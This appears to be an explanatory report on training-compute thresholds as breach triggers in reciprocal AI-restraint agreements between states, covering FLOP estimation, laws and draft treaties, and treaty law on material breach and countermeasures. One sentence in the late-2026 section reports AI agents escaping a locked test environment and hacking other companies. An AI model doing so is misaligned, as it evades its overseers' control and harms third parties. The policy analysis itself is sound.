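# Training-compute thresholds as breach triggers in AI agreements between states, and how algorithmic efficiency weakens them

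## What is a compute threshold, and what is reciprocal restraint?

A training-compute threshold is a rule that applies to an AI model once the arithmetic operations used to train it exceed a fixed number, such as 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). Legislators have written such thresholds into laws to determine which developers must report on their models, and drafters of proposed treaties have used them as ceilings. A threshold could also help if two rival states each promised to hold back on AI for as long as the other did. Each state would need a way to tell whether the other had kept its promise, and one obvious test is whether the other had carried out a training run above the agreed number. The quality of that test would depend on how closely the number of operations tracks the abilities of the resulting models, which are what the states fear, and on whether one state can establish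 the number for a model that the other has trained.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. FLOP/s measures speed, as the number of these operations a chip performs per second. A threshold applies to the total number of operations rather than speed, so a slow cluster of chips running for a year may reach the same total as a fast one running for a month.

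A language model consists largely of parameters, adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. Developers train it on text split into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. The model predicts the next token, and the training program then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. A training run is this process from start to finish. It begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text or other data. Post-training then shapes what the model can and will do. Developers may fine-tune the model on selected examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the program reinforces whatever led to success. Inference, the use of the finished model, also requires computing operations, and more of them if the model reasons at length before it answers.

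For pre-training, a short rule gives the approximate total:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations needed to train one parameter on one token. When the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The program then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. The count includes only active parameters because many large models send each token through only part of the network, and parameters outside that part add almost no computation.

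Suppose a developer trains a model with one trillion (10^12) active parameters on 17 trillion (1.7 × 10^13) tokens. Training would then use 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than a threshold of 10^26. An Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI data centres, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in a number format common in training. At 40% of that speed, 25,000 H100s would take about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP.

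Because the rule multiplies parameters by tokens, very different training runs can have the same total. A model with half as many active parameters, trained on twice as many tokens, also comes to 1.02 × 10^26. The formula ignores the quality of the data and the design of the model, so two developers with identical totals may produce models of quite different strength. The rule is also only an approximation. For instance, it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text the model handles at once.

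The rule for inference is similar, but the factor is two instead of six because using a model involves no backward step. The trillion-parameter model above uses about 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so it would have to process about 50 trillion tokens before inference had used as much compute as training. A popular service may well process that many. Taken literally, a limit on training compute does not restrict this use.

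### A promise with a condition attached

Two states, A and B, might each promise that no developer on their territory will train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, as long as the other keeps the same promise. This is reciprocal restraint, and the condition distinguishes it from a pause that one state undertakes alone. If B's developers exceed the threshold, A doesn't have to let B pull ahead, because A's own promise lapses or A may take a lesser step in response. The condition also gives B a reason to comply, since cheating gives it a head start only until A finds out.

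The states need such a promise because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather hold back together than race together, but each does best if it races while the other holds back, and worst if the reverse happens. If they choose only once and neither can bind the other, both race. *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, a newspaper column (Mahmood, 2026), applies the label to AI companies and describes the same race between the United States and China. Conditional promises offer a way out because the states choose repeatedly, and each can respond to what the other did last time. That works only if A can tell what B did, and soon enough for a response to matter, because a threat to respond to something nobody can observe deters very little.

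Mahmood raises the further difficulty that past strategic arms treaties either set equal limits for states of roughly equal strength or came about after one side had concluded that it could not win. According to the column, China's own production of AI compute is about 4% of America's, and US policymakers believe Washington should extend its lead to as much as two years before it negotiates. The historical claim is sweeping and rests on a handful of nuclear treaties, but the worry about equal limits also applies to compute. A state that can barely reach 10^26 operations gives up little by promising to stay under that limit, while a state with better training methods gets more out of every operation the agreement allows. A single limit for both sides, though easy to write down, may therefore be a poor measure of what each has conceded.

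### Crossing, breach and defection

Three events can occur separately under such an agreement, though people who discuss these agreements often conflate them. The first is that a training run crosses the threshold, which happens when its running total of compute passes 10^26 operations, whatever anyone intended or knew. The second is that a state breaches the agreement, which is a legal matter and depends on what the state undertook to do. The third is that a state defects, meaning that it abandons the restraint it promised. Defection is a matter of government policy, and outsiders usually have to infer it.

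Suppose a company in B plans a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The run goes well, so the engineers extend it, and somebody forgets to count a section they had to restart. The true total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is over the threshold. If B promised that no developer on its territory would cross the threshold, B is also in breach, even if its government learns of the run late, fines the company and has the model destroyed. It would be odd, though, to say that B had defected. If B promised only to forbid such runs and punish offenders, it has arguably not breached anything, because it did both.

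A state can also breach the agreement without crossing the threshold. If the agreement requires both states to admit inspectors to their data centres and B turns them away, B is in breach even if every training run in B is well under the threshold. A will also wonder why B refused the inspection.

In the case that matters most for a compute threshold, B's government tells its developers to focus on better algorithms and data. They train one model after another at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, each stronger than the last, until the newest surpasses anything A had expected from a run above the threshold. No run has crossed the threshold, so on a plain reading of the text B has not breached the agreement. A could still say, with some justice, that B has given up the restraint both states had in mind when they signed. B would reply that it agreed to a number and kept to it. If the agreement contains only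 the number, its text does not settle which of them is right.

The drafters of an agreement must decide which of these events will be the trigger, meaning the event that permits the other side to respond or stop complying. Crossing is the easiest to define, since it requires only a count of the compute used and a comparison with the threshold. Breach requires interpreting the text, and under treaty law a breach releases the other party only if certain conditions are met. Defection requires judging another government's intentions, which rivals are poorly placed to agree on. A threshold is therefore appealing because it replaces a judgment with a number. But a crossing may be innocent, as with the careless company, and a government may act in bad faith while staying below the threshold.

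### False alarms and missed breaches

Since A does not train B's models, it has to rely on evidence to judge whether B has broken the agreement. This can lead to a false alarm, where A concludes that B has broken the agreement when it has not, or a missed breach, where B has broken it and A fails to notice.

Better evidence would reduce both false alarms and missed violations, but with the evidence it has, A can reduce one only by increasing the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit is 10^26 FLOP and A's estimates of B's training runs may be too high or too low by a factor of two. A permitted run of 6 × 10^25 might then look like a violation at 1.2 × 10^26, and a forbidden run of 1.8 × 10^26 might look permitted at 9 × 10^25. If A reacts only to estimates above 2 × 10^26, no permitted run will trigger a reaction, but B could train with up to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the limit,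 and might go undetected. If A reacts to any estimate above 5 × 10^25, it will catch every violation but also accuse B over many permitted runs.

A missed breach lets one side advance, perhaps for years, while the honest side keeps holding back. After a false alarm, A resumes training above the threshold, believing it is entitled to. B knows it did nothing wrong, so it sees this as defection by A. Because B's promise was also conditional, B may then stop holding back too, and the agreement can collapse without either side having cheated. Analysts already worry about a similar misreading in cyber conflict. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the risk that rivals who deeply mistrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation.

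### Where matters stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no published agreement between states sets a binding limit on AI training. Support for slowing AI development has grown a good deal during the year, most visibly among the people who build the models.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The programmer Simon Willison recorded 1,324 signatures on his blog, including those of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers did not ask for a pause, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools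 to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They argued that no single company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They also wrote that the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do it (Fortune, 2026). Those tools would have to include an agreed test for when a rival has broken its promise.

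The letter did not specify exactly what would be paced. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. On that reading, a compute threshold is at best a proxy for the capability to be limited. They also doubt that every measure has to wait for reciprocity, arguing that a slowdown in the United States alone would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. That may be true while China is behind and relies on American work, but it would give the US government no assurance about what Chinese developers do on their own.

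Company leaders went further in September. On the 12th, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown, with independent auditors and international cooperation on rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed that AI development needed to slow (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). The US government responded on 29 September, when President Donald Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and no other state is a party to it.

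The United States and China have more contact than they did a year ago, but they have still agreed to very little that either could breach. The two governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached by mid-2026. The Geneva talks lapsed when the administration in Washington changed.

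Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start AI talks again. Before the first session, the consultant Paul Triolo expected the negotiators to try to agree on basic terms, such as what defines a frontier AI model, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. At a summit in Washington in late September, the two sides set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese State Council calls it AI.

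US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

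Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that both favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI but that they had not gone into what the phrase meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The firmest result was an understanding that neither country would use AI to launch a major military operation without human involvement, which Bessent described in an interview covered by AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week later, neither government had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The understanding covers how AI is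 used and does not limit what either country may train. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

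## Why was compute chosen, and which numbers do laws and draft treaties use?

An agreement between rival states can limit training compute before a model exists. Limiting capability directly would be ideal, but developers find out what a model can do by testing it after training, which may be too late if the model is sufficiently dangerous. This is the main argument for FLOP limits in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI has drafted a treaty to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every kind of mental work. For legal purposes, the draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and testing whether a model meets that definition would be dangerous.

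### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defended compute as a tool for domestic regulators, but most of its reasons carry over to treaties. A developer can estimate a model's training compute from its design and the amount of data before training starts. It has good reason to do so anyway, because a large run occupies tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars. A company that rents out chips can also tell how much computing a customer has used without seeing the customer's code or data, and Heim and Koessler thought this might help states verify promises to one another. Using more compute also costs more, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. At the rental price the paper assumed, which it called rather optimistic, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million.

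Compute also depends on hardware that very few companies can make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists this concentrated supply chain among the reasons compute appeals to policymakers, along with outsiders' ability to detect computing hardware, count it and deny others access to it. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC fabricates almost all of those chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Algorithms and data have no comparable bottleneck because they can be copied and sent electronically.

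Compute is also convenient because it can be stated as a number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft, points out that arms treaties often contain numerical caps because they prevent disputes over wording. One example it gives is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The comparison makes compute look slightly better than it is, because kilotons measure the power of the explosion itself, while a FLOP count measures the computation used to train a model and not how capable the model turned out to be.

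The case for using compute as a proxy for risk rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls steadily as developers use more compute for pre-training. Heim and Koessler argue that lower error tends to make a model better at practical tasks, and that a more able model tends to pose more risk. They accept that each of these links is loose. Ability can jump while error falls smoothly, and risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. They would therefore use compute only as a first filter to identify models that deserve attention, and then use tests of those models to decide what the developer must do. EU law already treats large online platforms this way, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users to assess their risks even though reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous.

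### How well does compute predict risk?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute predicts risk too poorly to serve as a threshold. She notes that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores for models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes much of this progress to better data and training techniques. She also argues that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, and that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

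The leaderboard examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare models by size, and a small model trained on more text can use as much compute as a large one. Her complaint about the missing justification is harder to answer, because Heim and Koessler concede high uncertainty about the risk at any given level of compute.

They reply that Hooker misjudges what the threshold is for. If a harmless model crosses it, the developer files some reports and runs some tests, and the tests correct the mistake. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues similarly that registering a model with the government has little downside, and that compute may be the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate models well themselves.

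This works for a reporting rule but not for a breach trigger, where a false alarm may end the whole agreement and later tests of the model will not restore it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rejects using compute thresholds to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is how a treaty ban would use them. Heim and Koessler are more permissive, but they think stricter rules should have higher thresholds.

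They also describe compute as hard to circumvent, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. They regard reductions in compute from better methods as natural progress rather than evasion. A domestic regulator can accept that distinction, but rival states will dispute it. If one state stays just below the threshold and attributes this to natural progress, its rival will call it evasion.

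Both papers date from 2024, and events since then have favoured Hooker on the science. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken only gradually, and doubted that improvements after pre-training would let a model catch up with others trained on far more compute. Within a year, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warned that a model below the threshold might match one above it if its operator used enough compute to run it. The Carnegie Endowment (October 2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations. The latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek did not, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can also get similar ability from less training compute through distillation, which means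 training a model on the output of a stronger one.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 would exceed 10^25. A threshold that once covered only frontier models could then include dozens of ordinary ones and still miss some that are efficient and dangerous.

Interest in AI oversight revived in Washington this year because of what a model could do, and had little to do with its training compute. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the White House then briefly explored government review of the most capable systems before release, but the order it issued in June made this early access voluntary.

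### The legal thresholds: 10^26 and 10^25

Legislators nevertheless kept the numbers. The 10^26 figure comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. A company developing or planning to develop a model above that level had to notify the government. It also had to report how it protected the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could use to run the model) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The general threshold was meant for the next generation of models, and as of July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above it, according to Heim and Koessler.

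President Donald Trump has since revoked the order, but its threshold of 10^26 operations is still in use. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics argued that a test that couldn't be updated would eventually capture routine development while missing smaller, more efficiently trained models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and a year later signed a lighter one, SB 53, which also uses 10^26. CSIS traces the high thresholds common in American state bills to Biden's order. The number seems to have persisted more because of precedent than because of any new evidence about where danger begins.

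SB 53 has two tiers of duties, according to the copy of the statute in the AGORA database of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Any developer that has trained a model above 10^26 operations, or started to, must publish basic facts about the model when releasing it. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The California Department of Technology must consider each year whether the definition still fits. New York and Illinois have since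 enacted their own laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold ten times lower. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But the developer may try to show that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model that used less compute. The threshold therefore determines whether the developer or the Commission must make its case first. Rival states could copy this arrangement only if they had a body that both trusted to judge such cases.

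Developers may cross the compute thresholds in SB 53 and EU law, as they could under Biden's order, and they break the rules only if they then fail to report, test or take the other required steps. If a treaty used one of these numbers as a ceiling, crossing it would itself be a violation.

### What the draft treaties would prohibit

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found compute thresholds in four. These are the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues; the "pause button" proposed by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025); *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues (2025); and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre (2025). The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's appendix, which agrees with the text of the MIRI draft.

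| Draft | Training prohibited above | Training supervised above | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | Post-training prohibited above 10^23 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents monitored |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Computing speed prohibited above 10^19 FLOP/s, licensed above 10^17 |
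| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Computing speed prohibited above 10^20 FLOP/s, licensed above 10^18 |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is less certain than the others. They describe 10^25 as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and say that crossing it triggers closer scrutiny, which is weaker than a ban. But their plan would stop training above some threshold, and Koopmanschap, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote a paper that lists 10^25 as a prohibition.

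The two drafts with a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP also limit computing speed. Miotti and colleagues' cap of 10^19 FLOP/s is about the peak speed of 10,000 H100s, and a cluster running at that speed without interruption would need over three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher and would allow the same run in about four months.

The drafts would treat a planned training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP very differently. Scher and colleagues would prohibit it, as would Al Ramiah and colleagues on the reading in the table. Aguirre would require a licence, as would Miotti and colleagues. The developer would have to notify the European Commission if it offered the model in the EU. The run would create no duties under SB 53.

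The MIRI draft ties the number to intent most closely. It treats unauthorised development beyond its training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Even an accidental crossing is therefore close to defection by definition. The draft softens this somewhat by requiring a state that discovers a forbidden run to halt and report it, after which the run may resume if the treaty's technical body approves.

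### How MIRI arrived at 10^24

MIRI did not calculate the amount of compute at which AI becomes dangerous, and its researchers say nobody can. Scaling laws predict a model's error on unseen text, and using them to find that amount would require linking that error to an ability such as automating AI research. The laws also hold only if algorithms and data quality stay fixed, but both are improving fast.

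MIRI's drafters based their limit on existing models. DeepSeek-V3, which they considered near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the open model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI judged that these models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, though possibly close to some dangerous abilities, and set the limit slightly below the compute used to train them. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

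Earlier treaties have set limits below what states already possessed. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Their own draft would let people keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 that they estimate had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these models' weights are public, so a ban on their use would be unenforceable, but the drafters think inspectors could still prevent large modifications. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which covers any further training of a model that predates the agreement.

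The lower figure of 10^22 has a more practical basis. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take roughly a week to reach it, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross it by accident. Models trained at that scale had also seemed harmless so far. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list.

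MIRI calls its choice of threshold a gamble that 10^24 FLOP will not be enough to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available when the agreement begins. It also bets that illicit research after that date will not make 10^22 FLOP enough. Both bets assume that the agreement restricts research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs. Two states that adopted the threshold without the research restrictions would be taking a bigger gamble than the one MIRI describes.

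The small margin between 10^24 FLOP and DeepSeek-V3's training compute could also disappear before an agreement takes effect. MIRI expected that to happen one to two years after its proposal. It cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and noted that newer data suggest a faster decline. Even at the threefold rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-V3 with 10^24 FLOP after one year.

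### Why the ceilings differ a thousandfold

The highest ceilings in the table are a thousand times the lowest, although all four drafts aim to prevent dangerously powerful AI. The MIRI draft and the two with a ceiling of 10^27 each have a supervised band that spans a factor of a hundred, with a ban above it, but they differ in where they put the band.

Much of the gap probably comes from where each plan sets its ceiling relative to existing models. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A ceiling of 10^27 is above that range and lets developers keep scaling up under licence, while a ceiling of 10^24 is below it and would stop new training at a scale that many developers had already reached. MIRI says its final aim is to prevent superintelligence, not to freeze AI at its current level, but it recommends staying below the frontier because it does not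 know how far above it training could safely go.

Drafters also have to weigh the risk of setting the ceiling too low against the risk of setting it too high. If it is too low, the world gives up useful AI and inspectors must look for small clusters. MIRI acknowledges that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, but gave this little weight. If the ceiling is too high, somebody may legally train a catastrophic model. People who think such a model would mean human extinction will accept difficult inspections and the loss of much useful AI to avoid it.

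Evidence cannot currently settle the disagreement, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a catastrophic model, and the uncertainty spans more than a factor of a thousand. Negotiators would therefore have to bargain over the threshold, and the state with the most chips would have the most to lose from a low one.

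## When would crossing the line entitle the other side to stop complying?

Suppose states A and B have ratified a treaty that bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and a run in B exceeds that limit. Under the general law of treaties, the breach leaves the treaty in force and gives A at most a right to suspend or end it after giving notice and waiting. States may write a different rule into their treaty, and they would have to do so if they wanted a crossing to release the other side immediately.

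### Material breach

The general rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. China is a party. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. However, the State Department accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Article 60 lets a state suspend or end a treaty over a breach only if the breach is material. A breach is material if a state renounces the treaty without any right to do so (repudiation) or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty written to cap training runs, the cap is obviously essential. The duty to admit inspectors probably is too, since nobody could check the cap without it, so B could commit a material breach by refusing inspectors, even if it trained nothing.

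Read literally, this test depends on the importance of the provision, regardless of the size of the violation, so a run of 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP would be as material as a run of 10^27. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of US foreign relations law (1987) requires the violation itself to be significant, but other commentators keep to the literal reading. A treaty on compute could avoid this dispute by stating how far a run must exceed the threshold to count as a material breach.

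If B's developers stay at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP while better algorithms make each model stronger than the last, A has no remedy under Article 60, because B has violated no provision. Article 62 sometimes lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. Nobody who drafts a compute limit today could plausibly claim not to have foreseen algorithmic progress. MIRI's drafters chose their limit partly with such progress in mind.

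### Suspension, termination and notice

If state B materially breaches a treaty with state A, A may invoke the breach as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. If the treaty has more parties, the others may suspend or terminate it, either with B alone or for everyone, only by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and B. Any other innocent party may suspend it for itself only if the treaty is one in which a material breach by one state radically changes every party's position. Disarmament treaties are the usual example, and a cap on AI training would presumably qualify, since each state holds back because the others do. Even then, no state may terminate the treaty on its own.

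A must also follow the procedure in Articles 65 to 67. It notifies the other parties in writing of what it intends to do and why, then waits at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead. If B objects, as it surely would, the states must seek a peaceful settlement, and after twelve months either may start non-binding conciliation. China opted out of conciliation when it joined the convention.

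A cluster of 25,000 H100s takes about 116 days to perform 10^26 operations, so B could complete most of another large run during the three months A had to wait. A would therefore plead special urgency, which the convention does not define.

Responding too early is also risky. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had a treaty to dam the Danube together. After Hungary abandoned its share of the works, Czechoslovakia began building a dam on its own territory to divert the river alone, and in May 1992 Hungary gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty. In its *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* judgment (1997), the International Court of Justice held that Hungary had acted prematurely, because Czechoslovakia did not breach the treaty by building the dam, only by diverting the water that October. By the same logic, B would not breach a treaty that limits only training runs by building an enormous data centre,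 or even by buying the chips for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

If A waits too long, however, it may lose its right to stop complying. Under Article 45, a state that knows about a breach but acts as though the treaty were unaffected may no longer be able to invoke the breach. This would be a problem for A if its spies had learned of B's run from a source they wanted to protect, because invoking the breach could expose the source.

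The treaty's own provisions on breach override Article 60. A and B could therefore shorten the wait from three months to ten days, or make A's promise lapse automatically once an agreed body confirms a crossing.

### Countermeasures

A may prefer to keep the treaty and put pressure on B. The 2001 articles on state responsibility, adopted by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, allow an injured state to take countermeasures. These are normally illegal acts, such as withholding something A owes B under a treaty, and A may use them only to bring B back into compliance. A must first call on B to comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights. It must stop once B complies, and it may not use force.

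Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury. In the Danube case, Slovakia, as Czechoslovakia's successor, argued that diverting the river was a justified response to Hungary's walkout. The court agreed that Hungary had broken the treaty but found that taking most of the water from a shared river was disproportionate.

If B has carried out a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the rules on countermeasures do not suit a run of the same size by A well, though that is the obvious proportionate response. A should choose measures that let it return to its obligations afterwards, and its engineers keep the knowledge they gain from a large run even if A deletes the model. In a treaty with many parties, A also owes its restraint to states that have done nothing wrong, while countermeasures may suspend only what A owes to B. Ending the sharing of technical data with B or suspending B's inspection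 rights would be easier to justify as countermeasures. A doesn't need a breach to justify tightening its chip exports if no treaty forbids this.

### When a company's run counts as the state's

Companies train the leading models, so A also has to connect a company's run to B's government. Under international law, a state by default does not answer for private conduct. It does answer for its own organs, even when officials exceed their orders, for private bodies that exercise governmental authority, and for private conduct that it instructs, directs or controls. The International Court of Justice has read "control" narrowly. In its *Nicaragua* judgment (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States because it lacked proof that Washington had effective control over the operations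 in question. By that standard, a subsidy or a government shareholding would not make B responsible for a company's training run.

A government can still become responsible for private conduct by adopting it afterwards. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible for the initial seizure only because it had failed to protect the building. The court treated the militants' acts as Iran's own once Iran's leaders had endorsed the occupation. If B's government discovered an illegal training run and handed the model to its army, A could similarly argue that the run had become B's act.

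Even if B is not responsible for the run itself, it may have breached its own duty to prevent it, depending on the treaty's wording. In the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty (formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*), each side undertook "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" tests above the limit. The draft by Scher and colleagues has each party agree not to conduct training above the limit and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. Under the draft's wording, a government can argue that it never permitted a run it didn't know about.

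A duty to "prevent" crossings might not make B responsible for all of them either. In 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, the International Court of Justice read the duty to prevent genocide as a duty to use all means reasonably available, which a state can fulfil even if it fails to stop the crime. If A wants B to answer for every crossing, however diligent B has been, the treaty should require B to guarantee that none occurs.

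### Four runs over 10^26 FLOP

The easiest case is a deliberate run by the state. If B's defence ministry trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in its own data centre, the run is B's act and violates the central provision by a wide margin. This is a material breach on any reading. A may give notice that it will suspend the treaty or, if there are only two parties, end it.

Suppose a company in B reaches 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP by disguising its run as the work of several customers, without the government's knowledge. The run is not attributable to B. If B guaranteed that no company would cross the threshold, it is still in breach, and arguably in material breach. If B promised only reasonable efforts to prevent such runs, A has to show that B's supervision was negligent, so the dispute is about audits and staffing instead of FLOP. B's later conduct may matter more than the run itself, because A has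 little reason to think B has defected if B stops the run, reports it and punishes the company.

If B guaranteed the result, it breaches the treaty even if it overshoots by accident, say by 5% because of a counting mistake. Under international law, a breach does not generally require intent. The defence of force majeure requires an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control, and careless bookkeeping is neither. Whether the breach is material depends on whether its size matters, which is disputed. A could reasonably demand an explanation and ask B to delete the model, but suspending the whole treaty over 5% would look like a pretext.

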